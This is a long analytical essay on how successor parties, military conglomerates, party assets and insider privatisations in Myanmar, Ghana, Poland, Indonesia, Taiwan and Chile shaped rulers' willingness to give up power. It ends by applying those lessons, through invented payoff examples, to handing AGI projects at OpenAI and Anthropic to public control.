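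The junta held elections in three rounds, on 28 December 2025 and on 11 and 25 January 2026. No voting took place in 67 of the 330 townships, which reduced parliament to 586 seats, according to The Independent's *Military-backed party secures Myanmar election win with opposition excluded*. ARY News' *Myanmar junta chief elected vice-president* (2026) reports that the NLD could not stand, that Suu Kyi was serving a 27-year sentence, and that the junta had made criticising the vote a crime.

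The USDP won about 80 percent of the elected seats but only about 44 percent of the lower house vote, even though its main rival wasn't running. It received about 5.8 million votes, roughly as many as when it lost in 2020, though people in fewer places could vote this time.

According to people close to both sides whom Michaels cites, Min Aung Hlaing and his allies tried to limit the size of the victory of the army's party, the USDP, because its leaders had been telling intermediaries that they would keep him from the presidency. The two sides were still discussing how to share power in mid-March. Khin Yi, the former general who chaired the party, became speaker of the lower house, and Min Aung Hlaing became president.

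Min Aung Hlaing could not be president and command the army at the same time, so on 30 March he handed his command to a close aide, Ye Win Oo. The Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar's parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* reports that parliament elected him president on 3 April with 429 of 584 votes. The USDP and the military officers in parliament together held about 500 seats, so dozens of them must have voted for one of the other two candidates, who also came from the army's camp. ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026) reports that in July he promised elections in 2027 in the areas that had missed the vote.

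After giving up the army, Min Aung Hlaing set about gaining control of the party. In early September the USDP postponed its congress because of a leadership dispute (Aung Zay and Sa Tun Aung, *Myanmar military proxy USDP postpones congress amid leadership rivalry*, 2026). The congress met on 19 and 20 September and re-elected Khin Yi. Afterwards a spokesman announced that Min Aung Hlaing was now a member but did not say what position he would hold (DVB, *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party*, 2026). The spokesman denied any tension between Min Aung Hlaing and Khin Yi. Min Aung Hlaing now depends on a party he does not lead and on a commander who, like him in 2011, was expected to be obedient but may not always obey.

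### Whether the USDP was ever a successor party

By Loxton's definition, the USDP could have been an authoritarian successor party only between 2016, when an elected opposition took office, and the coup. Even then, its status is doubtful. Loxton said in his interview with Gultasli that a regime is authoritarian if it lacks any one of free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and protection for a broad range of civil liberties.

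Myanmar's elections in 2015 and 2020 were free enough for the ruling party to lose and for the opposition to govern. But most Rohingya could not vote, civil liberties were weak, and voters had no say over a quarter of parliament or over the men who ran the police. *Ruling but not governing*, an article on the period before the coup, calls this a tutelary regime, in which elections worked but the army guarded its privileges and vetoed reforms. After 1990, Chile also had appointed legislators and an army its president could not control, yet Loxton counts it as a democracy. The difference is one of degree, since Chile's appointees made up less than a fifth of one house and none of its ministers had to be serving officers.

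Calling the USDP a successor party in those years is therefore defensible but generous. It is not one now, because it stopped abiding by democratic rules when it supported the coup, and it governs a country whose army chose which parties could compete. If Myanmar democratised again, the party could qualify once more.

### Ghana's NDC after 2000

Like Myanmar's generals, Jerry Rawlings had taken back power from an elected government when he was younger. He led a coup in June 1979, handed over to an elected president that September, and overthrew him on 31 December 1981. Between the coups, the civilian government forced him out of the armed forces and had its agents watch him. He had no party in parliament or role in government.

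When Rawlings's vice president, John Atta Mills, lost the 2000 presidential election, Rawlings let the winner, John Kufuor, take office. This time he had a party, the NDC, which remained by far the largest opposition force and could reasonably hope to win the next election or the one after. The 1992 constitution also shields members of his military government from prosecution for what they did in power, and parliament cannot amend those clauses, so this protection did not depend on the party winning elections.

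Comparing 1981 with 2001 supports the view that a party helps, because both cases involve Rawlings. But much else had changed by 2001. He was twenty years older, the constitution barred him from a third term whoever won, and Ghana depended on foreign donors who would have punished a coup.

After the NDC lost power, a court jailed two of Rawlings's former ministers in 2003 over a failed rice project, and a national commission held hearings on abuses under his rule. Even so, the party kept to elections. It lost again in 2004, later returned to office, and gave up power when it lost in 2016. Its candidate, John Mahama, rejected the result of the December 2020 election, a month after the USDP rejected the result of Myanmar's. Both parties went to court and lost. In Ghana the dispute ended there, and Mahama won the presidency in 2024.

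### Poland's former communists

Unlike the NDC, which lost narrowly enough to expect to return to power, Poland's communists were defeated in June 1989 about as completely as the USDP was in 2015. Their deal with the Solidarity movement guaranteed them and their allies nearly two thirds of the seats in the lower house, but Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest.

For about a year, the arrangement that followed in Poland looked a little like Myanmar's. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law in December 1981, became president, and communist generals ran the defence and interior ministries under a prime minister from Solidarity. But by the summer of 1990 both ministers had left office, and Jaruzelski agreed to leave early so that voters could choose a president. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, won that December.

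Poland's communist party dissolved itself in January 1990, and some of its members founded the Social Democracy of the Republic of Poland (SdRP). Loxton, drawing on Grzymala-Busse, attributes the SdRP's recovery to a "usable past", a record of reform and of talking to the opposition that it could show voters, and to the administrative skills its members brought from the old party. An alliance led by the SdRP came first in the 1993 parliamentary election, and its leader, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, beat Wałęsa in the 1995 presidential election. In 1996, with the former communists in the majority, parliament dropped proceedings against Jaruzelski over martial law.

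The alliance lost power in 1997, won it back in 2001 and lost it again in 2005, handing over power peacefully both times. The New Left, the party's present descendant, has been a junior partner in Poland's government since December 2023.

### What was different in Myanmar

The size of the defeat does not distinguish Myanmar from Poland. The Polish communists could not have known in 1989 that they would be back in government within four years, so the hope of winning again cannot be why they gave up power. That hope probably better explains why they stayed loyal to democracy afterwards, since by the time they lost in 1997 they had seen that a defeat could be temporary. The USDP had no such experience, because it won only when the NLD was absent and did worse in each free vote than in the one before.

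Control of the armed forces matters more. Polish officers had answered to the party and, through it, to Moscow. In 1989 the party was collapsing and Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it, so nobody was in a position to order the officers to overturn the election, and they had little reason to obey if someone did. In Ghana the new president became commander-in-chief and appointed the heads of the armed forces. Myanmar's army chose its own commander, earned its own money and controlled the police. It had created the party and did not need it to rule.

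An army in that position can let its party compete and still reverse the result. This makes it easier for generals to permit an election, as they did in 2010 and 2015, but it also makes their acceptance of the result much less reliable. A stronger USDP would probably have postponed the problem by giving the generals a president they liked, but people still would not have known what the generals would do after a defeat.

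## Companies and funds that kept former rulers' wealth

When the party of Myanmar's generals fell to 33 seats in the 2020 election, the army still owned two of the country's largest business groups, so the generals did not depend on the party for money. A company can keep paying its beneficiaries whoever governs, so in principle it could protect outgoing rulers whose party has no chance of winning elections. Whether it does depends on how easily a later government can seize the company and whether the company pays the people who decide to leave power.

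### Myanmar's army conglomerates

The junta that took power in 1988 founded Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL) in 1990 and the Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC) in 1997. *The economic interests of the Myanmar military* (2019), by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, reports that the two companies together own 120 businesses, in fields from jade mining to insurance, and have close ties to 27 more. Each owns a large bank. The commander-in-chief chairs the group of seven senior officers that oversees MEHL. MEC reportedly belongs to the Ministry of Defence and answers to the army's quartermaster general. Neither company had published its accounts by 2019, and the mission cites an analysis suggesting that the ministry left MEC's earnings out of its budget.

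In 2017, a deputy defence minister valued MEHL at 161 billion kyats, or 119 million dollars. This seems far too low, because MEHL held 49 percent of Myanmar Brewery, a joint venture with the Japanese company Kirin that made an operating profit of 115 million dollars in 2019 alone. Partners like Kirin supplied the capital and ran the business, while MEHL contributed land, permits and connections.

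Amnesty International's *Military Ltd* (2020) provides the best evidence on who receives dividends from Myanma Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL), the Myanmar military's conglomerate. It draws on a company filing and a confidential shareholder report for 2010–11. By 2020 MEHL had 381,636 individual shareholders, all serving or retired military personnel. Another 1,803 shareholders were institutions such as regional commands, battalions and veterans' associations, which held about a third of the shares. Between 1990 and 2011 the company paid nearly 108 billion kyats in dividends, 95 billion of it to military units.

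Amnesty converts the 108 billion kyats in dividends to about 18 billion dollars, but acknowledges using the official exchange rate of about 6 kyats to the dollar. The market rate was about 800 when Myanmar gave up the official one, according to Asia Pathways, and about 1,300 in 2006–07, according to the Harvard Ash Center. Most of the dividends date from the later years, so they were probably worth somewhat more than 100 million dollars. That is still a large sum, and the army did not have to account for it to anyone outside.

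The dividends gave soldiers a reason to stay loyal, although most received very little. Higher ranks could own more shares. In the command that covers Rakhine State, officers had 416 shares on average and other soldiers had 36. At that year's dividend of 300 kyats a share, the average officer received roughly 150 dollars and the average ordinary soldier 13. Min Aung Hlaing, later the commander-in-chief, had 5,000 shares and received less than 2,000 dollars. Myanmar Now's *Activists expose shareholders of MEHL, the military's secretive conglomerate* reports that the army sold the shares for only 1,000 kyats each, so the return that year was 30 percent. The company also stopped paying 35 people, including an intelligence officer who had defected to the United States, for reasons such as desertion or imprisonment.

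MEHL protected the army as an organisation more than it enriched particular generals, who had other sources of wealth. The UN mission found strong business and family ties between the army and private conglomerates known as "crony companies".

In March 2016, the month the National League for Democracy took office, MEHL announced that it would convert the Ministry of Defence's shares into shares held by soldiers, units and veterans. This made little difference at first because a serving officer ran the ministry, but it meant that a future civilian minister would not gain control of the shares. The conversion also gave hundreds of thousands of military families a stake in the company, which would make it harder to nationalise.

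No elected government tried to take over either conglomerate. Both had been exempt from income and commercial tax since 1998 but lost the exemption in 2011, under Thein Sein. By 2017–18 MEHL was the third largest taxpayer in the country. Some activists have suggested that business interests were a motive for the 2021 coup, a claim the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar report exposes businesses linked to Myanmar military senior general* discusses. The NLD did not seem to pose much danger to the companies, though international scrutiny of them had grown since the UN report.

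Foreign governments did more damage to the army's companies after the coup. The United States and Britain put MEHL under sanctions in March 2021. Britain's sanctions entry, copied in Firmas.lv's *Myanmar Economic Holdings Public Company Ltd*, cites MEHL's part in raising funds for the army's operations against the Rohingya in 2017. Kirin announced that it would end its partnership with MEHL, and in 2023 it sold its shares in their brewery back to the brewery itself, which left MEHL in control of the business. The sanctions deprived the army of a partner and access to dollars, but it kept the company.

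### The Indonesian army's businesses

Indonesia's armed forces had raised their own money for decades. Human Rights Watch's *Unkept Promise* describes protection payments from private companies, the leasing of public land, and businesses owned by military foundations and cooperatives. The number of these businesses was unknown, and estimates reported by Inter Press Service ranged from 200 to more than 1,500.

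In 2004, six years after Suharto fell, a new law ordered the armed forces to give up their businesses within five years. In 2005 the army sold its stake in a private bank, Artha Graha, for 12.1 million dollars, and Solar Daily reports persistent rumours that the military was moving assets to private allies before the state could take them. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia reform military business* (2007) explains that the government's plan left out the foundations and cooperatives through which the armed forces held most of their companies.

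In October 2009, a few days before the deadline for the Indonesian government to take over the military's businesses, President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general, issued a decree that created a team to supervise them instead. The armed forces still controlled 23 foundations and over 1,000 cooperatives, which owned 55 companies. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia military business reforms totally inadequate* (2010) gives their gross assets in 2007 as 350 million dollars and their profit as 28.5 million. Sihaloho's *Military maintains business empire despite 2004 ban* (2010) reports that the armed forces denied failing to dismantle their business empire.

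The official profit was less than a hundred dollars a year for each member of the armed forces, and it did not reach them equally. Human Rights Watch's *Too High a Price* quotes Juwono Sudarsono, then the defence minister, as saying in 2005 that the "upper echelon of the military elite" still enjoyed the benefits. It also quotes Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, a senior general at the ministry, who objected that "business is autonomy" and bad for the chain of command. Commanders who earn their own income have less reason to obey their superiors, so an army may have its own reasons to give up its businesses.

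Indonesia's officers kept their companies mainly because the government was in no hurry to act, so they did not have to threaten anyone. That slowness did not protect Suharto's own foundations after he died. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered one of them, Supersemar, to repay about 4.4 trillion rupiah (more than 300 million dollars), although the state has recovered only part of it.

### The Kuomintang's assets

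The KMT, which once owned one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates, kept its wealth for a generation after democratisation began. The party could protect the money as long as it won elections. When the DPP took the presidency in 2000, the KMT and its allies still had a majority in the legislature and blocked a bill to recover the assets. Meanwhile, the party sold some of its best-known holdings, including its film company, Central Motion Picture.

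Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) first won both the presidency and a legislative majority in January 2016. That summer it passed a law on "ill-gotten" party assets and set up a committee to enforce it. The committee decides whether an organisation was affiliated with the Kuomintang, the former ruling party, and whether it got its property unfairly. JusticeInfo describes the committee's powers as moderate, since it can only fine organisations that refuse to cooperate, and they can appeal its decisions to the administrative courts.

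In November 2016 the committee ordered the KMT to hand over all its shares in two investment companies, Central Investment and Hsinyutai, within 30 days. A party official called the order the "ugliest page in the history of democracy" (Shih and Hetherington, *KMT slams resolution, vows legal action*), and the party went to court. The two companies accounted for about 15.6 billion of the 18.9 billion Taiwan dollars that the KMT still held at the end of 2017 (Taipei Times, 2018). The 18.9 billion was then worth roughly 600 million US dollars.

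The case took more than seven years. Judges doubted whether the law was constitutional and referred it to the constitutional court, which upheld it in August 2020 (Taipei Times, 2020). A lower court ruled against the KMT in 2021, and the supreme administrative court rejected its appeal in January 2024. The committee took over the companies' stock only after this ruling, the first time it had taken over shares (Taipei Times, 2024).

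The Chinese Women's League, a nominally private organisation, held 38.1 billion Taiwan dollars outside the party's accounts, about twice what the KMT reported (Hioe (2024)). The committee accused the league of sheltering the party's assets from scrutiny and froze its money in 2018. It also froze 5.6 billion held by a youth organisation and 11.8 billion held by Central Motion Picture, which the party had already sold. By 2023 the committee had nationalised only about 53 billion, though its chairman said it had reclaimed more than 100 billion (Taipei Times (2023)).

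The KMT has also won some cases. In July 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court threw out an order for it to pay NT$3.2 billion for land it had sold. According to Focus Taiwan's *KMT wins legal battle over NT$3.2 billion party asset penalty* (2026), the law covers only property that the party got for nothing or for a price clearly below market value, and the courts found that the party had not acquired the land in that way. The party has resisted only through lawsuits and votes. It has survived losing most of its money, and in 2024 it again became the largest party in the legislature.

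### Chile's copper law

Chile's copper law gave the armed forces a share of the state's income, so they did not have to run a business. The law dates from 1958, but Pinochet's government made it much more generous. Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* reports that the armed forces received 10 percent of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company, with a minimum of 180 million dollars a year. The money went into three secret accounts at the central bank, one each for the army, navy and air force, and parliament did not oversee them. The armed forces also nominated one of Codelco's directors.

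The law funded the armed forces regardless of who won elections, and gave them more when copper was expensive. In some years during the boom of the 2000s and early 2010s, they received more than a billion dollars from governments led by Pinochet's former opponents. The armed forces could spend the money only on buying and maintaining military equipment, according to the official text in the Diario Oficial (2016). This protected their strength rather than officers' incomes. Some army personnel still used false invoices to embezzle money from the fund, as journalists revealed in 2015. Auditors had missed this partly because they had to inspect the accounts in secret.

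Successive governments tried to replace the law. According to Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), the think tank named after the UDI's founder, a working group designed a new system in 2006, with minimum and maximum budgets and a special fund, but the government dropped it in 2008. Congress repealed the law in 2019, under a right-wing government that included the UDI. Codelco's payments to the state will end gradually. The armed forces accepted a multi-year fund in the law's place. They gave up the privilege peacefully, nearly thirty years after Pinochet left the presidency, because the new arrangement still guaranteed them money for weapons.

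### State firms sold to insiders

Outgoing rulers can also privatize state property while they still control its sale. This is harder to reverse than ownership by the army or a party, because the assets then belong to individuals and courts treat them like any other private property.

In Hungary and Poland, managers of state firms began moving assets into private companies before the communists lost power. Laws passed in the late 1980s allowed them to set up these companies, which bought or leased the best parts of the firms they ran. The Hungarian sociologist Elemér Hankiss argued at the time that officials who could convert their power into property had less reason to fight for the party. This is plausible, but those who gained most were often managers and younger officials, rather than the party leaders and police chiefs who could have ordered a crackdown.

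The results were worse in countries with weaker courts. *The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations* (Urzúa, Gonzalez and Prem, 2020) cites research which found that insiders in Bulgaria's mass privatisation extracted as much as 85 percent of firms' value. In Russia, buyers paid too little, stripped the firms and used the money to bribe politicians and block reforms. But a state can take such wealth back, as Russia's did. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a former official of the communist youth league, bought the oil company Yukos cheaply in the 1990s and later financed opposition parties. The police arrested him in 2003, and the state broke up his company.

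Urzúa and colleagues studied Chile, where Pinochet's government sold firms for about 3.6 billion dollars in all. The government wanted to make the economy more efficient, but also to win the united support of business owners after the 1982 crisis and before the 1988 plebiscite. Because the records contain almost nothing about who bid, the researchers examined the 50 privatised firms that had filed annual reports. For each sale, they measured how far the price fell below the book value of the shares and how many of the buyers and directors had worked for the regime. An algorithm that groups similar cases identified 22 "controversial" firms, which the government had sold cheaply to people close to Pinochet.

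Before the sales, these firms were smaller than the other 28 but had about the same debts and profits. On the day after Pinochet lost the plebiscite, their shares fell about 7.5 percentage points more than the others' did. Investors evidently thought that the owners had been getting favours from the regime and would lose them. The table compares the two groups afterwards, adjusting for industry and for size and finances before the sale.

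| Outcome | Controversial firms compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Had a loan from the state bank, 1988–90 | 30 points more likely |
| Employed politicians as directors under democracy | 25 points more likely |
| Employed politicians from the new governing coalition, 2005 | 40 points more likely |
| Financed political campaigns | 31 points more likely |
| Had directors named in the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies | 36 points more likely |

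The owners did not need the political right to return to office, because they could hire people from the other side. Urzúa and colleagues say they can't tell whether the sales created politically connected firms or only helped existing ones survive. The buyers might have formed connections in any government. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 50 firms, though the pattern is consistent.

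### Penta and SQM

One of the 22 firms was SQM, a fertiliser and lithium producer, which the government sold to Pinochet's son-in-law, Julio Ponce Lerou, who became a billionaire. In 2014 and 2015 prosecutors began to investigate whether SQM and the financial group Penta had secretly financed politicians. They alleged that people close to candidates sent the companies invoices for work that nobody had done. The companies allegedly paid the invoices and deducted the payments from their taxes, so the treasury covered part of donations that did not appear in any campaign's accounts.

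Penta mostly paid politicians from the UDI. Jovino Novoa, a former UDI president who had been an undersecretary under Pinochet, received a suspended sentence in 2015 for tax offences. In 2018 a court sentenced Penta's two owners to four years of supervised release and ordered them to attend ethics classes, which many Chileans found laughable.

SQM spread its money much more widely. El Austral's *Sobreseen a Pablo Longueira por delitos tributarios pero seguirá imputado por cohecho* (2019) lists the accused. They included a Christian Democrat senator, a former Socialist senator and Pablo Longueira, a former UDI senator whom prosecutors suspected of taking a bribe over a law on mining royalties. Another was Marco Enríquez-Ominami, a left-wing presidential candidate whose father died fighting Pinochet's secret police.

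In a 2017 settlement with American authorities, SQM admitted to improper payments of about 15 million dollars and paid more than 30 million in penalties. In October 2025 a Chilean court acquitted everyone who was still on trial, by two votes to one. According to El Ciudadano's *SQM Case*, the majority found that the prosecutors had taken too long, weakened their own evidence and failed to prove that the invoices were false. The indictment also did not describe the intent required for several of the tax offences, according to the text of the decision, *Veredicto SQM* (2025). Senator Claudia Pascual objected that some of those involved had admitted to false invoices early in the investigation (Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Es como decir nunca hicieron nada", señala senadora Pascual sobre absolución* (2025)).

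In 2016, Chile banned companies from donating to campaigns, largely because of these scandals. Pinochet's son-in-law had secured ownership of SQM, and nobody took the company away from its owners. However, SQM extracts lithium from a salt flat that it leases from the state, and an elected government could renegotiate the lease. In 2024, the company agreed to give Codelco a majority stake in a joint venture there.

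### When money changes a ruler's decision

The earlier inequality illustrates how much a company could matter, again with invented numbers. In the original example, staying was worth 40 to the ruler, and he left if his party had more than a 56 percent chance of winning. Suppose he also owns a company worth 30 to him, which he loses only if someone overthrows him. Staying is then worth 0.8 × 130 − 0.2 × 200 = 64 and leaving is worth 90w + 20, so he leaves if his party has more than a 49 percent chance of winning.

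The effect is small because the company makes both staying and leaving more attractive. It favours leaving only because he would lose it if he were overthrown. If a new government would seize it half the time after his party's defeat, the threshold goes back up to 56 percent and the company makes no difference.

A ruler without a party, who would lose 50 by leaving, is much harder to persuade to leave. If his chance of being overthrown is 20 percent, the company has to be worth more than 450, or four and a half times the full benefits of dictatorship. If the chance is 40 percent, the threshold falls to 75. Money that he gets only by leaving works better, and a payment of just over 90 would persuade him even at the 20 percent risk.

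MEHL, the Indonesian foundations, the KMT's companies and the copper fund already enriched their beneficiaries under the dictatorship, so the beneficiaries had a reason to protect these arrangements but only a weak reason to give up power. The late privatisations came closer to paying officials to give up power, because those who expected the regime to end could take property they might not otherwise have got. Even then, the money often went to relatives, managers and business allies rather than to the people who controlled the army.

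Keeping this wealth also depends partly on votes. The KMT lost its companies only after it lost the legislature, and the Indonesian army kept its businesses because elected politicians did not enforce their own law. An owner without a party can buy influence in several parties through payments like SQM's, but this is illegal in many countries and can lead to prosecution. An army can defend its property by force, which makes army-owned companies the most secure of these arrangements. They are also the most dangerous to a democracy, because officers with their own income can withstand a budget cut after a coup.

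Pinochet's own savings did him little good. In 2004 American investigators found that Riggs Bank in Washington had helped him hide millions of dollars, which embarrassed supporters who had believed he was honest. Chilean judges charged him with tax fraud the following year. In 2018, after his death, the Supreme Court ordered the state to confiscate about 1.6 million dollars from his estate.

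## Whether a party or company could ease the handover of an AGI project

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Governments may try too, alone or together. Whoever controls such a project could end up with more power than a democracy would want to leave with them. Like outgoing rulers, they might hand over control more readily if they could keep some income or influence through a successor party, company, foundation or fund.

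Handing over a project here means giving control of its systems to a body that answers to the public, such as an elected government or an international organisation. Nobody has yet done this with an AGI project. Loxton, Slater, Wong and Geddes studied countries, so applying their findings to a laboratory is an extrapolation. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### What each holder would lose

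A company's founders have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the company's seven founders was to sell about 3.4 million shares and keep about 240 million. At the offer price of 83 dollars given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), each remaining holding is worth about 20 billion dollars.

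But money may not be what would keep these founders in place. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they mean it, a government buyout would offer them something they care little about.

Influence, and assurance about how others would use the systems, are harder to replace. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People who believe this about themselves will think a handover endangers everyone, and no payment will change their minds. They resemble Guzmán, who cared more about Pinochet's constitution than about his own party.

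Outside investors are easier to satisfy, since most of them mainly want a return. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Microsoft has a more complicated claim on OpenAI. It received about 27 percent of the company in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that it may use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel verifies. A government that took over OpenAI would have to honour that contract, buy Microsoft out or fight it in court. Whoever took over Anthropic would also inherit its contracts with suppliers, to which it has promised roughly 900 billion dollars over many years, nearly all of it for computing.

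Founders have less reason than dictators to fear prison, though they risk lawsuits and fines. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI in July 2026, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Founders would face much greater legal risk if they had used their AI systems to commit crimes.

Officials who ran an AGI project for a government are closer to the people in Loxton's cases, because they would lose their posts and the next government could put them on trial if they had used the systems to spy on opponents. A state in a joint project could instead lose a military lead, and its leaders would want assurance that nobody would turn the systems against their country.

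### When a vehicle would change the decision

In the earlier example, a ruler who tries to keep power gets 100 if he succeeds and loses 200 if someone overthrows him. If he leaves, he gets 80 if his party wins and loses 10 if it doesn't. For an AGI project, winning can mean that the holders' organisation gets the licence to run the project under public supervision. Overthrow can mean that a government seizes the project or that rivals take it by force.

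With a 20 percent chance of overthrow, staying is worth 40, and the holders hand over if their chance of winning the licence is above 56 percent. If they also receive a stake worth 20 after leaving office, whether or not they win the licence, handing over is worth 90w + 10, where w is their chance of winning. The threshold then falls to 33 percent.

Shares that founders would get for handing over the project are a stronger inducement than shares they already hold. As with the ruler's company in the earlier example, a stake that the holders already own cuts the threshold only to 51 percent.

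The table shows how the thresholds change with the chance of overthrow.

| Chance of overthrow | Value of staying | Chance of winning needed, no stake | Chance of winning needed, stake worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 56% | 33% |
| 10% | 70 | 89% | 67% |
| 5% | 85 | Not even certainty is enough | 83% |
| 2% | 94 | Not even certainty is enough | 93% |

If the chance of overthrow is only 2 percent, a vehicle worth 80 isn't enough to persuade the holders to hand over the project, even if they are certain of winning. So the argument for a vehicle depends heavily on how secure the holders feel.

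AI companies had reason to feel insecure in 2026. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay the wider launch of its latest model and ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from foreigners, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The government lifted the order after Anthropic gave assurances that it had already made fixes. Neither step came close to a seizure, but both companies complied. A government can also cut off the chips, electricity and data centres that a company depends on.

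A government with its own AGI project is much safer than a company with one, because it commands the police and the army. If the systems could also do the work of soldiers, censors and informers, its officials might reasonably put the chance of overthrow near 2 percent. A company could become as safe if its systems were powerful enough to protect it. A party or company that lets outgoing leaders keep influence is therefore most useful before the systems reach that point.

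During that time, a party or company has considerable advantages. Holders of the project who expect a decent life after the handover have less reason to hide their progress or resist an order. The people who built the systems also know most about how those systems fail, and a party or company that kept them employed would preserve that knowledge. As Ziblatt argued about European conservatives, people who expect to do reasonably well under new rules are less likely to try to overturn them later.

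The calculation treats holders as selfish, but some may not be. Founders who think a race to AGI could kill people might accept much less than 80 to end it if their rivals also stopped. Founders who distrust the government would demand more, or refuse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have already set up

Both companies have unusual rules about who decides and who gets paid. These rules would affect how a handover to the public works, though neither company wrote them for that purpose.

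OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that after a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares. The warrant becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers. According to a later tax filing, reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025.

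The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. Safety and security decisions also need its approval, and it can halt the release of a model. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original plan, lists these powers among the improvements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained.

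The Foundation's control comes from a special share that is separate from its equity. Bracy, who leads one of the groups campaigning about the restructuring, warns investors that the Foundation could sell all its equity and still control the board. It could also, in principle, keep its equity and give the special share to a public body. The Foundation would then be a very rich charity with no say over the AI systems, which is close to what a handover needs. The transfer would presumably need the consent of the attorneys general, and it would need the consent of the Foundation's own directors. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of those directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

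Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company went public, describes two shares that control the company but have no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, the Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the founders holds the other, the Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally.

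In practice the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can elect the other three. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs a board committee's consent to fill its fourth seat, and that the founders are likely to control this committee. If so, the founders have a say over the seat that gives the trust its majority. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

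The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter before it went public, reports that the agreement governing the trust was not public as of early October 2026. It is therefore hard to know under what conditions shareholders could dissolve the trust.

| Who | Money | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of the company in October 2025, plus the warrant | Appoints and removes the whole board, can halt releases |
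| Microsoft, in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Appoints no directors, but may use the technology until 2032 |
| Anthropic's founders | About 3.2% of Class A shares each | 50.1% of general votes, three of seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven directors, one reportedly with consent |
| Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | 14.6% and 13.4% | No vote on general matters |

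Anthropic's founders have arranged to give up most of the money but keep their votes. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 percent of his shares and still have a say over the 50.1 percent. The founders could fairly argue that this protects the company's mission from investors who want quick profits, but it does not help a public that wants control of the systems. A handover would require the founders to give up their votes while keeping some of the money.

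Control of OpenAI and Anthropic is already separate from the right to their profits, so neither company would have to be broken up or bought whole. A public body would have legal control of OpenAI if it held the company's special share, and of Anthropic if it held both of its single shares.

### Political vehicles

A party would suit founders badly because they have no branches, local notables, or record in government that voters remember. They do have money, and AI systems that could write campaign messages for millions of people. A party built on those assets might win votes without much real support, which would make it harder for voters to judge it and vote it out.

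Officials, by contrast, usually belong to a governing party already, so Slater and Wong's reasoning applies to them directly. A president whose party expects to win the next election has less to fear from a law that puts an AGI project under the legislature and the courts, since his own side may soon be working under that law. He would be very reluctant, though, to leave an unrestricted project to his opponents. Strict limits on what any government may do with the systems, such as a ban on using them against domestic opponents, would therefore help him accept defeat. This would provide the mutual security Dahl describes without a successor party.

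Reserved board seats give former holders influence that does not depend on voters or customers. They would ease the founders' fear of misuse, because a director can see what the organisation is doing and object. But they are the closest equivalent to the unelected seats that blocked constitutional reform in Chile and Myanmar. A minority of seats without a veto would be much less dangerous, especially if they expired on a fixed date.

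Anthropic's founder share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of its seven founders still at the company, which could take decades. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. Shareholders will need longer to replace the board, so the founders' arrangements will affect the company for some time after they leave.

An advisory council is the weakest form. Its members could inspect the project, question its managers and publish their concerns, but could not vote. According to loops, Anthropic's charter similarly requires the company to notify the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A public body could give former holders a similar right to be notified. This would give some assurance to founders who worry that the systems will be misused, but those who think nobody else can run the systems safely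 would probably find it worthless.

### Commercial vehicles

Under OpenAI's 2019 design, its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps, allowing what the title of McKay's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* calls "Unlimited Investor Returns", because the company needed capital and investors disliked the limit. A cap does little if the people it limits can renegotiate it when it begins to cost them money, so it would have to be written into a law or a contract that outsiders can enforce.

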